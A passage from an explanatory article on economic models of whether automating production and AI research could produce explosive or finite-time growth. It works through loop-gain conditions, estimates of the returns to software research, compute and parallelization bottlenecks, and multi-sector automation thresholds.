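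ChatGPT's contribution was a short proof, since the text that Jones pasted into the prompt already defined γ and said that a singularity occurs when γ exceeds 1. The substitution is a standard one for Bernoulli equations, in which a quantity's growth depends on a power of its own level. Anyone who knows some calculus can check the threshold in a few lines without having to trust ChatGPT.

### How much automation the threshold requires

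The exponents α and β can also be read as the shares of tasks that machines perform, an interpretation Aghion and colleagues take from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. If production combines many equally important tasks in a Cobb–Douglas function, and machines perform a fraction α of them, then capital has an exponent of α. Automating more production tasks therefore raises α, and automating more research tasks raises β.

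If σ is 1 and machines perform the same share x of tasks in production and research, the loop gain is x/((1−x)(1−φ)). It exceeds 1 when

x > (1−φ)/(2−φ)

The following table gives this threshold for several values of φ, along with two cases in which production and research are automated to different degrees.

| Effect of past ideas, φ | Share needed if production and research are equally automated | Share of research needed if capital's exponent in production stays at one third | Share of production needed if research is fully automated |
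|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | none |
| 0 | 50% | 67% | any share above zero |
| −1 | 67% | impossible | 50% |
| −2 | 75% | impossible | 67% |
| −5 | 86% | impossible | 83% |

If λ is 1, the row for −2 matches the estimate of returns to research that Trammell and Korinek cite. In that case, automating research alone would not reach the threshold, but automating three quarters of research and three quarters of the tasks in production would just reach it.

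Full automation of both leads to blow-up for any value of φ, as in Trammell and Korinek's model, because the factor 1/(1−α) grows without limit as α approaches 1. Even if φ were −10, the threshold for blow-up would be automating 92% of tasks. Trammell thought this could have been the chapter's headline result, and complained in his review for The Unjournal that the chapter never quite stated it.

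The percentages depend on the Cobb–Douglas form, which allows plentiful automated work to make up for scarce human work. Aghion and colleagues point out that if tasks are poor substitutes, the remaining human tasks hold back growth, and explosive growth requires automating all of them. A count of tasks from a list of occupations is also not comparable with the table, because the model gives all tasks equal weight, whereas in a real laboratory one step that nobody can automate may determine how long the whole project takes.

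AI might also change φ. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is the burden of knowledge, which means that researchers must learn more before they can reach the frontier. An AI system that can absorb much more of the literature than a person may escape this limit. The other is that people have already made the easier discoveries. AI may be better at making the harder ones that remain, but it doesn't create new easy ones. An estimate of φ from human research may thus be too low for AI research, but φ could still be negative.

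The model also assumes a fixed saving rate, which Seth Benzell, the chapter's other reviewer, considered a serious omission. In his own models, young workers save out of their wages, so automation that reduces wages can also reduce saving and even lower output for later generations. The saving rate affects the constant c₁ but not γ, so a lower fixed rate only delays blow-up. A saving rate that fell towards zero quickly enough as the economy automated would prevent it.

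The model also holds research effort constant. Aghion and colleagues warn that people may have less reason to do research when innovations come quickly, because each new product soon replaces the last and inventors have little time to profit. In the model in their appendix, machines perform one stage of each innovation and people perform the next. As the duration of the machines' stage approaches zero, the return on the human stage falls to zero and growth tapers off. This objection is serious while human research remains essential, but it carries less weight for research that a government funds or that a firm needs for its own operations.

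### Adding compute, data and energy

An AI company buys several inputs that can grow along with output. The model extends to them easily if they combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. Suppose the economy spends a fixed fraction of output on each input, and the price of each input relative to output stays constant. The inputs then tend towards fixed proportions as investment accumulates, and together they act like one larger stock of capital. Their exponents therefore add:

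γ = σ·Σβ / ((1−Σα)(1−φ))

Σα is the sum of the purchased inputs' exponents in production, and Σβ is the sum of their exponents in research. Both sums exclude any input that cannot grow.

Consider an invented economy in which σ is 1 and φ is 0. The exponents are as follows.

| Input | Exponent in production | Exponent in research |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capital | 0.30 | 0 |
| Compute | 0.10 | 0.40 |
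| Data | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Energy | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.60 |

If the economy can buy more of everything in the table, the loop gain is 0.60/0.50, or 1.20, and output eventually becomes infinite. If energy is fixed, the totals fall to 0.45 and 0.50, so the loop gain is 0.50/0.55, or 0.91, and blow-up is impossible. If data is fixed as well, the loop gain is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67.

Energy has an exponent of only 0.05 in production, but holding it fixed takes the loop from supercritical to subcritical because it weakens both halves of the loop. The research total falls by a sixth, and the share of production that cannot be expanded through investment rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Holding data fixed instead would have the same effect, because data and energy have the same exponents.

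The result is at least as sensitive to φ. With all four inputs expanding, the loop gain falls to 1 when φ is −0.2 and to 0.4 when φ is −2. Showing that this hypothetical economy blows up would require knowing φ much more precisely than anyone does.

A loop gain of 1.20, where η is about 1.09, does not imply rapid growth either. If ideas initially grow by 2% a year and capital keeps the pace the model tends towards, output grows by 3.8% a year at first. Its growth rate takes 275 years to double, and output becomes infinite after 550 years. Automation could start the process at a faster pace, which would shorten the time to blow-up in proportion. If ideas grew by 20% a year at the start, blow-up would take 55 years.

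Even a loop gain γ below 1 can make an improvement much more valuable. Suppose an invention permanently raises the productivity of investment. The direct gain feeds into research, which raises output again, and the total gain is eventually 1/(1−γ) times the direct one. That is about 3 times when γ is 0.67 and 11 times when it is 0.91. The full effect takes many cycles of the loop. A policymaker concerned with the next few decades would have little reason to treat a γ of 0.91 as safe and a γ of 1.20 as catastrophic. The loop's speed and the size of the initial improvement matter at least as much as whether γ exceeds 1.

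This version combines all research into a single stock of ideas. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector helps research in others.

### AI workers as an accumulable input

Labour has the largest exponent in the production function of most economies, and so far it has been treated as fixed. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask what happens if AI can do nearly all the work people do. A firm could then use its output to buy chips and electricity that do the work of additional workers. Labour would become accumulable, so its exponent would be added to Σα, which would then cover almost all of production.

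Their argument draws on economic history. For most of the past, better technology fed more people, and more people produced more ideas. Growth accelerated over the centuries, as a model with increasing returns predicts. The link broke when birth rates fell in richer countries and extra output no longer led to more people, but AI workers would restore it.

The condition that Erdil and Besiroglu derive is, in the notation used here,

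Σα + λ/(1−φ) > 1

This condition is the same as γ > 1 when σ is 1 and research uses only purchased inputs, with λ as their exponent. For λ/(1−φ) they use 0.32, from the same US estimate that Trammell and Korinek cite. Growth therefore becomes hyperbolic if the exponents of the accumulable inputs in production add up to more than 0.68. The exponent of ordinary capital is about one third, far below this threshold, but those of capital and AI labour together come close to 1.

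Full automation also leaves much more room for error than the invented economy above does. If land and other fixed inputs keep an exponent of 0.05, the loop gain is 0.32/0.05, or 6.4. If the returns to research were half the estimate, it would still be 3.2. The conclusion is therefore robust to errors in the exponents, but it could fail if some fixed input is essential and hard to replace.

Erdil and Besiroglu define "explosive growth" as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by at least 30%, about ten times the usual rate. They do not forecast infinite output. Growth can meet their definition without a loop gain above 1, and two of their three arguments do not rely on one.

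The first of these two assumes no technical progress at all. Labour has an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3, and people invest in both. With these numbers, output can grow by more than 30% a year if the cost of an AI system that does one person's work is below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost at about $15,000, using 2023 hardware prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. An investment rate of 20% would then be enough. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all its output. The calculation omits the cost of robots and assumes that depreciation is small. On the other hand, the price of computing has been falling, and software might become more efficient than the brain.

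Their other argument concerns a one-time jump in output. If people still do 10% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, unlimited AI work on the other 90% would raise output a hundredfold. That increase would count as explosive growth if it happened within about 17 years, but not if it took 50. Unlimited AI work is a generous assumption, because Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

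### The objections that Erdil and Besiroglu weigh

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth. Several, such as the objection that governments might restrict AI, amount to saying that AI will not perform enough tasks in practice. They think restrictions would be hard to maintain for decades because the economic and military gains from AI would be so large. They compare the problem to nuclear arms control, which has slowed proliferation without stopping it. They also point out that Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery secret, even though it banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. They conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth.

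Automation might also be slow because some tasks, particularly physical ones, need far more computing or data than others. A 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years would average only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the transition would take so long, and consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible case. Over 35 years, the same rise would average 30% a year, which is their threshold for explosive growth, so whether this objection holds depends on a fairly small difference in timing.

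Unreliable AI systems could have a similar effect if people had to supervise them. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth might not occur if people still did a quarter of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were as low as one third. Output would then rise about eightfold in total. They regard both numbers as pessimistic. They are more dismissive of the argument that consumers will insist on services from other people, which they rate as very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

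Two of the objections bear directly on the loop gain. Research may be harder than the estimates imply, which would lower λ/(1−φ), or it may not be possible to accumulate land, energy and other inputs, which would lower Σα. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it very unlikely that difficult research would prevent explosive growth, mainly because their calculation of the cost of AI workers does not need technical progress. They take fixed inputs more seriously. They derive a rough 40% chance from the history of growth that a new bottleneck appears before growth accelerates tenfold. Their own estimate is well below 40%, because they think that the 0.68 needed for hyperbolic growth is much lower than the returns to scale economists have measured, and that AI workers could still produce explosive growth for a time as they replaced human labour. They consider the evidence on particular inputs ambiguous,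 although the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and people have built on less than 2% of habitable land.

These reserves show physical room for more output, but not that firms could expand power stations and transmission lines by 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu address construction speed by citing China, where output grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by as much as 15% in single years. They suggest that doubling this rate is feasible when AI helps with the work. That is possible, but they cite no country that has sustained such a rate.

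The remaining objections are that official statistics would miss the growth, that earlier technologies such as electricity and computers did not accelerate growth, and that physical laws limit it. Erdil and Besiroglu think the first is unlikely to matter and the other two are very unlikely to. Their answer on earlier technologies is the most persuasive, because none of those technologies let firms buy a general substitute for workers. Anyone who appeals to the historical record therefore needs another reason to think that AI will be similar.

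Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all tasks. They warn against multiplying the odds for the nine objections, because several of them would be true at once if intelligence were less useful than expected. Their verdicts are judgements rather than outputs of the model, which supports the narrower claim that the loop gain is well above 1 for most plausible returns to research if AI labour is a good substitute for human labour and its supply can grow with output.

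## Software research on a fixed stock of compute

The AI workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument multiply because firms spend output on chips and electricity. AI labour could also grow without new purchases. If researchers halve the computing needed to run an AI system, existing chips can do twice as much work. When that work is AI research, it can produce further savings. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that this loop could be fast, because a company can use better software almost immediately. Loops that run through chip design and production usually take years.

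### From better software to more researchers

Let C be the stock of compute that runs AI researchers, and let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work obtained from a given quantity of computing. If AI does all the research, research labour is

L = C·A

With labour as the only other input, the equation for new ideas is dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ, where δ is now a constant that scales the speed of research. Substituting for L gives

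dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(λ+φ)

Software efficiency, A, affects research through φ, the effect of past ideas, and through λ, because it determines how many AI researchers the chips can run. With compute, C, fixed, A follows the power-law equation with p = λ + φ, so it reaches infinity in finite time if λ + φ exceeds 1. Doubling the compute would speed up research by about half if λ is 0.6, but it would not change p.

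Most of the literature states the same test as a ratio. If λ + φ is above 1, then λ is above 1−φ, and as long as φ is below 1 we can divide:

λ/(1−φ) > 1

This ratio, usually written r, measures the returns to software research. If research labour is permanently 1% larger, software eventually becomes r% more efficient than it would otherwise have been. Since a 1% gain in efficiency also supplies 1% more AI labour, r is the loop gain of the software loop. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and r is 1.2.

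Some earlier models assumed the exponent instead of deriving it. In Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), AI takes over its own engineering once it matches people, and its rate of improvement is then proportional to A². In his example, AI takes about ten years to catch up with people and a little over two more to reach infinity. But an exponent of 2 requires something like λ = 1 and φ = 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate one another's work and proportional improvements never get harder to find.

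Ord notes that the equation describes an explosion in efficiency, or in the quantity of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. Chan and colleagues extend it to more capable systems by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, an assumption they call questionable. The equation also assumes that AI does all the research, which is not yet true. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that its AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

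### Estimates of the returns to software research

Estimates of r for software are much higher than the 0.32 for the US economy. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had their best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into software efficiency by working out how much faster an older version would have to run to play as well. They measured research effort by the number of test runs its developers completed each day. Their best fit was λ = 0.39 and φ = 0.52, so r is 0.83.

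For each of four other fields, they had only one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. They started from very broad assumptions about the exponents and updated them on that single observation. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill gave newer estimates for three subfields of AI, also measuring effort by counting authors. Tadepalli (2026) lists two of these estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last two rows of the table are from Ho and Whitfill, and the others are from the 2024 survey. The interval for chess is calculated from its standard error of 0.15.

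| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Computer vision (2025) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (2025) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the field with the best data has the lowest estimate. Only two of the intervals exclude values below 1. The one for logic solvers deserves little weight, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the field's rate of progress from a remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The other is for language models, the most relevant field here, and its lower end is barely above 1.

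A quick way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For Stockfish this gives 55% over 23%, or 2.4, almost three times the value from the full fit. This shortcut is reliable only when both efficiency and research effort are growing at steady exponential rates.

These estimates of r may be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues warn that compute grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger computers. That would make r too high for a loop in which compute is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a system's initial training, which would make r too low. Counting authors could bias r either way, depending on whether people in neighbouring fields also contributed and how fast their numbers grew. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*,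 a 2025 paper that reviewed the earlier estimates, found the evidence for hyperbolic growth inconclusive, and the later estimates are not conclusive either.

The figure for the whole economy is no more reliable. Erdil and colleagues re-estimated it from the same US data and got about 0.25, but they could not reject the hypothesis that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

### How soon blow-up would come

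The ratio r determines whether the software loop blows up, but how soon it does so depends on how far the exponent exceeds 1. This excess is λ + φ − 1, or equivalently (r−1)(1−φ), so two loops with the same r can blow up at very different times.

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, so r and the exponent are both 1.39. They assume that software improvements currently double training efficiency in 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The equation reaches infinity two months later. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds random variation to the same equation and uses these exponents only as an illustration.

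A λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas duplicated work should make λ at most 1. The following table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and varies the exponents. The last row uses the default values from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, although the research input in that model is spending rather than labour.

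| λ | φ | r | Exponent | Progress ten times as fast | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | −0.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 23 months | 26 months |
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.39 | 1.17 | 37 months | 41 months |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 60 months | 67 months |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 75 months | 83 months |

The first three rows have the same r, but blow-up takes more than twice as long in the third as in the first. These cases are hard to tell apart using historical data. If research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, their growth rates determine only the ratio of λ to 1−φ, not the two values separately. In the US productivity data, the two series are so closely correlated that 67 years of observations are only about as informative as three for estimating the separate exponents.

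Efficiency also cannot improve for ever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, after full automation, software efficiency could rise by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16 before reaching its limits. In the first row, progress becomes ten times as fast once efficiency has risen about 370-fold, which is far below these limits, so they would not prevent a large acceleration. In the last row, the same acceleration requires efficiency to rise by a factor of about 3 × 10^12, which could be beyond the limit.

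### Experiments that need compute

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) model research effort as a CES function of labour and experimental compute, and raise that effort to the power λ. The loop gain is then r multiplied by the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour.

How labour's elasticity changes as AI labour grows depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If ε is above 1, labour's elasticity approaches 1, and the original test, r > 1, still applies. If ε equals 1, labour's elasticity stays constant. If ε is below 1, it falls towards zero, because extra researchers have too few experiments to work on. Blow-up would then require φ to exceed 1, which would let progress accelerate to infinity even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill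 and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

In the middle case, where r is 1.2, the loop blows up only if compute's exponent in research effort is below one sixth. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds. If the exponent equals that share, r would have to exceed 3, which is near the top of their interval for language models.

Whitfill and Wu estimated ε from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory minimises its costs, its compute per employee should rise with wages relative to the price of compute, and ε measures how strongly. Their estimate from 27 annual observations was 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

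They then measured compute by the number of experiments a laboratory could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour and experiments work only in fixed proportions. The results differ because the price of a unit of computing fell, while the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near their scale rose faster than wages.

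Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute and assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

An important question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also tend to need the most compute to find and validate. This favours the second estimate. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and more research might improve those methods. However, extrapolation would change Whitfill and Wu's threshold only if the advantage it gives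 kept growing along with AI labour.

A compute bottleneck could still allow a large temporary speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that, under a CES function with ρ = −0.2 (ε = 0.83), unlimited AI labour would raise the pace of software progress about 30-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute, the exact limit on the increase in research effort is 2^5, or 32-fold. If λ is 0.6, this increase in effort speeds up progress only eightfold, and if ε is 0.5, effort can at most double. The pace would then decline as ideas became harder to find.

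### Limits on parallel research

The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens, or fragments of words, a day. AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens per attempt at research tasks, in attempts lasting up to eight hours. If one attempt counts as a researcher's daily work, the computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's.

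If λ were 0.6 at every scale, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 63 times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI, disputes this extrapolation. The standard equation has diminishing returns to extra researchers but no upper limit on the speed of progress, so it implies that enough researchers could make any improvement in ten minutes. Trammell argues, for example, that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity that quickly, because they would have to identify, make and test changes, probably several times over.

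He proposes that effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so training time is one limit on parallel work. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid duplication and learn from one another's results.

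Suppose that when software becomes 1% more efficient, the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises by π%. Once this limit binds, the exponent in the software equation is φ + λπ instead of φ + λ. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, the exponent falls from 1.1 to 1.04 if π is 0.9, so blow-up takes 2.5 times as long from the same initial growth rate. If π is 0.83, growth is only exponential, and lower values also rule out blow-up. These outcomes correspond to Trammell's cases, in which parallelization technology keeps up with the supply of researchers, lags behind but still permits an explosion, or improves only fast enough for exponential growth.

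If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, r appears to exceed 1, and many modellers conclude that automated research would lead to an explosion. Trammell argues that this does not follow, because the historical data come from a period when a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit and are therefore weak evidence of how quickly the other limit can rise. In his model, as in theirs, the software loop does not explode if algorithms have improved more slowly than inputs have grown.

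Trammell does not claim that the limit will bind. AI researchers can share code and experimental records without years of training, so automation could bring a large one-time increase in the number that can work together. Individual systems could also get better at choosing what to investigate, which would speed up research without adding researchers. No one has measured π. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see at what group size extra agents stop helping and how better coordination tools change that size.

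### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

In the equation L = C·A, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research and divides the research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute supplies on those tasks. In this model, the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

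Progress in efficiency or capability alone cannot sustain an explosion. If efficiency improves but capability does not, the tasks that people still do limit research. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI work can raise research output at most about 370-fold while people do 10% of the tasks, and about 134,000-fold when they do 1%. If capability improves without efficiency, AI can do more tasks, but the same compute has to cover all of them.

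Blow-up therefore requires two ratios to exceed 1:

- Efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort
- Capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1−ε) × growth rate of research effort)

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and the growth rates come from a period of steady growth. In the long run, the slower margin determines the pace. Aghion and colleagues' requirement of full automation is met only in the limit. The automated share is below 100% at every finite level of technology, but if both conditions hold, it approaches 100% quickly enough to permit blow-up.

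To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Their weighted average implies that efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold annually. Staff numbers at leading laboratories have grown at a rate of 0.86. The ratio of the two rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

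Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. He then uses 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how work is spread across tasks of different lengths. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He calculates capability returns of 3.45.

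Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Capability returns exceeded 1 in 85% of them, efficiency returns in 56%, and both in 49%. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of simulations, which he regards as the more robust result.

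The capability figure extrapolates a long way, because the longest of the 96 tasks took people 18.5 hours and research projects can last for months. The efficiency figure depends heavily on the measure of progress. The estimate based on the price of running AI systems has half the total weight and gives a ratio of 1.36 by itself. Another of the four estimates counts only gains that do not depend on the scale of computing, and its ratio is about 0.10. Tadepalli gives it a weight of one sixth, but it may deserve more in a model where compute is fixed, because some of the gains counted in the other estimates may have required larger computers.

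Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If experimental compute counted as a research input, the growth rate of inputs would rise from 0.86 to about 1.15, and the efficiency returns would fall to 0.80. On the other hand, AI that chose research directions better than the best people would count only as a gain in efficiency on that task, so the model could fail to predict an explosion driven by better judgement.

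## Investment in chips and the share of research that must be automated

The software loop holds compute fixed, so it excludes the compute gained by buying more chips or designing better ones. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022.

Their article summarises a model that Davidson and Halperin published in 2026 with the economists Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. The model has several research sectors, including AI software, computing hardware and technology for the rest of the economy. AI does some of the tasks in each sector and in ordinary production, which creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and chips supply more AI labour to do research on software and chips. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and people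 spend part of the extra output on more chips.

### The condition for a network of sectors

A simplified version with four growing stocks shows how such a condition works. S is software efficiency, H is chip quality (the computing that a dollar's worth of chips can do), A is technology in the rest of the economy, and K is capital. If chips are a constant share of capital, the supply of AI labour is proportional to S·H·K.

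Let f be the share of tasks in an activity that AI does. In a Cobb–Douglas function, 1% more AI labour has the same effect on that activity as f% more labour of every kind. Let r be the returns to research, λ/(1−φ), which differ between sectors. The table below shows the percentage by which each stock in the left-hand column eventually rises when the stock at the top of a column rises by 1%. It counts only direct effects, including the effect of a stock on itself through the AI labour it supplies.

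| | Software | Chip quality | General technology | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | r_S·f_S | r_S·f_S | 0 | r_S·f_S |
| Chip quality | r_H·f_H | r_H·f_H | 0 | r_H·f_H |
| General technology | r_A·f_A | r_A·f_A | 0 | r_A·f_A |
| Capital | f_K | f_K | 1/(1−α) | f_K |

These sixteen numbers form a matrix. Multiplying it by a list of percentage gains in the four stocks gives the further gains that those gains cause. For one mix of gains, the further gains have the same proportions as the original ones, scaled by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. If this eigenvalue is above 1, each round of gains is bigger than the last, and the stocks reach infinity in finite time.

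The loop gain γ applies to the special case in which capital and ideas are the only stocks. The largest eigenvalue is then the square root of γ, because a trip round the loop takes two steps. This eigenvalue exceeds 1 exactly when γ does.

With four stocks, we can find the threshold without calculating the eigenvalue. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. Software then improves by r_S·f_S per cent and chip quality by r_H·f_H per cent. Capital rises by f_K per cent because AI does more production, and by a further r_A·f_A/(1−α) per cent because general technology improves. AI labour is the product of software, chip quality and capital, so these gains add up. Growth is explosive if they come to more than the original 1%:

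r_S·f_S + r_H·f_H + f_K + r_A·f_A/(1−α) > 1

Davidson and Halperin's network is more general because a discovery in one sector can also directly help researchers in another. These links would make the matrix entries larger and the threshold easier to reach.

### Where the 13% threshold comes from

The threshold depends on the returns to research in each sector. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives estimates of about 1.2 for software and 5 for chip technology. For general technology we can use the US figure of 0.32, and for α one third. Each percentage point of tasks that AI takes over then adds to the left-hand side of the condition in proportion to these weights:

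| Activity | Weight |
|---|---|
| Chip research | 5.00 |
| Software research | 1.20 |
| Production | 1.00 |
| General research | 0.48 |
| Total | 7.68 |

If AI does the same share of tasks in all four activities, that share must exceed 1/7.68, or about 13%. Davidson and colleagues report the same threshold from their own calibration, which uses the labour share of income and published estimates of the returns to research.

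They also write that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods. The weights above do not support this, because chip research counts only five times as much as production, though about ten times as much as general research. The figure of ten therefore seems to fit a comparison with research that improves final goods, and the gap between chip research and production is probably smaller than they say.

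Chip research accounts for almost two thirds of the total weight, so the 13% threshold depends mostly on the estimated returns to that research. Forethought points out that human cognitive work may be only about 60% of the inputs to hardware research. That would lower the returns to cognitive work from 5 to 3, and the threshold would rise to 18% if the other inputs did not grow. If chips came close to physical limits and the returns fell to 1, the threshold would be 27%.

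Growth rises steeply well before the threshold. If the population grows by 1% a year, the simplified version gives these long-run growth rates for output.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Long-run output growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% a year |
| 5% | 2.3% |
| 7% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 5.7% |
| 12% | 16.6% |
| Above 13% | explosive |

Growth doubles at 7%, close to the 8% that Davidson and colleagues find in the full model. An economy at 12% would be changing far faster than any in history, whereas they acknowledge that one slightly above the threshold could take many decades to diverge.

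### Automating all of software research

AI is unlikely to automate every sector at the same pace, and software research is an obvious place to start. Davidson and Halperin therefore simulate an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of tasks elsewhere. When calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, their model reaches a singularity within six years.

In the simplified version, software research contributes 1.20 in this case and the other sectors together contribute 0.32, three quarters of which comes from chip research. Software would pass the threshold on its own if its returns really were 1.2, but the other sectors lower the returns it needs from 1 to 0.68. All the central estimates of software returns given earlier are above 0.68, including the 0.83 for computer chess, which is below the threshold when compute is fixed.

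The simulation's result is less certain if software researchers need compute for experiments. If experiments have an exponent of two thirds in research effort, a software loop with fixed compute needs an r above 3 to blow up. The required r is much lower if investment can add compute. At r = 1.2, 1% more compute eventually makes software 2% better, so AI labour rises by 3%. If AI does 5% of tasks elsewhere, that extra labour leads to 0.97% more compute, slightly less than the initial 1%. If AI does 6%, it leads to 1.17% more.

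Investment in chips can therefore sustain a software loop that would otherwise die out. However, the 5% in the simulation is then very close to the threshold. A small error in any of the returns would change the answer, so an estimate of six years would be hard to defend.

### Tasks that only people can do

Like the thresholds for capital and ideas, all these figures assume that tasks combine in a Cobb–Douglas function. Under that assumption, a thousandfold increase in AI labour on 13% of tasks has the same effect as multiplying labour on every task by 2.5, and further increases always help. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, even unlimited AI labour on those tasks raises effective labour by at most 32%, including the gain from moving people to the other 87%.

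Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out bottlenecks, which they expect to matter. As AI workers become abundant, each additional one contributes less, and growth that started above the threshold fades. They call this "endogenous dampening", following Jones and Tonetti.

In their extension of the model, explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. When AI labour is already abundant, effective labour grows at 1/(1−ε) times the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. If ε is one half and the human share falls by 5% a year, effective labour grows by about 10% a year. But a share that falls by a constant percentage never reaches zero, so this growth is only exponential. Blow-up requires the human share to reach zero at a finite date, at least in the limit.

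If tasks are poor substitutes, an economy could pass the 13% threshold without any lasting acceleration, so the threshold is not a useful milestone to watch for in surveys of AI use. Lasting acceleration would depend on how quickly AI takes over the remaining 87%. That speed is an assumption in the bottleneck argument and is not determined by the returns to research.

### Forethought's three loops

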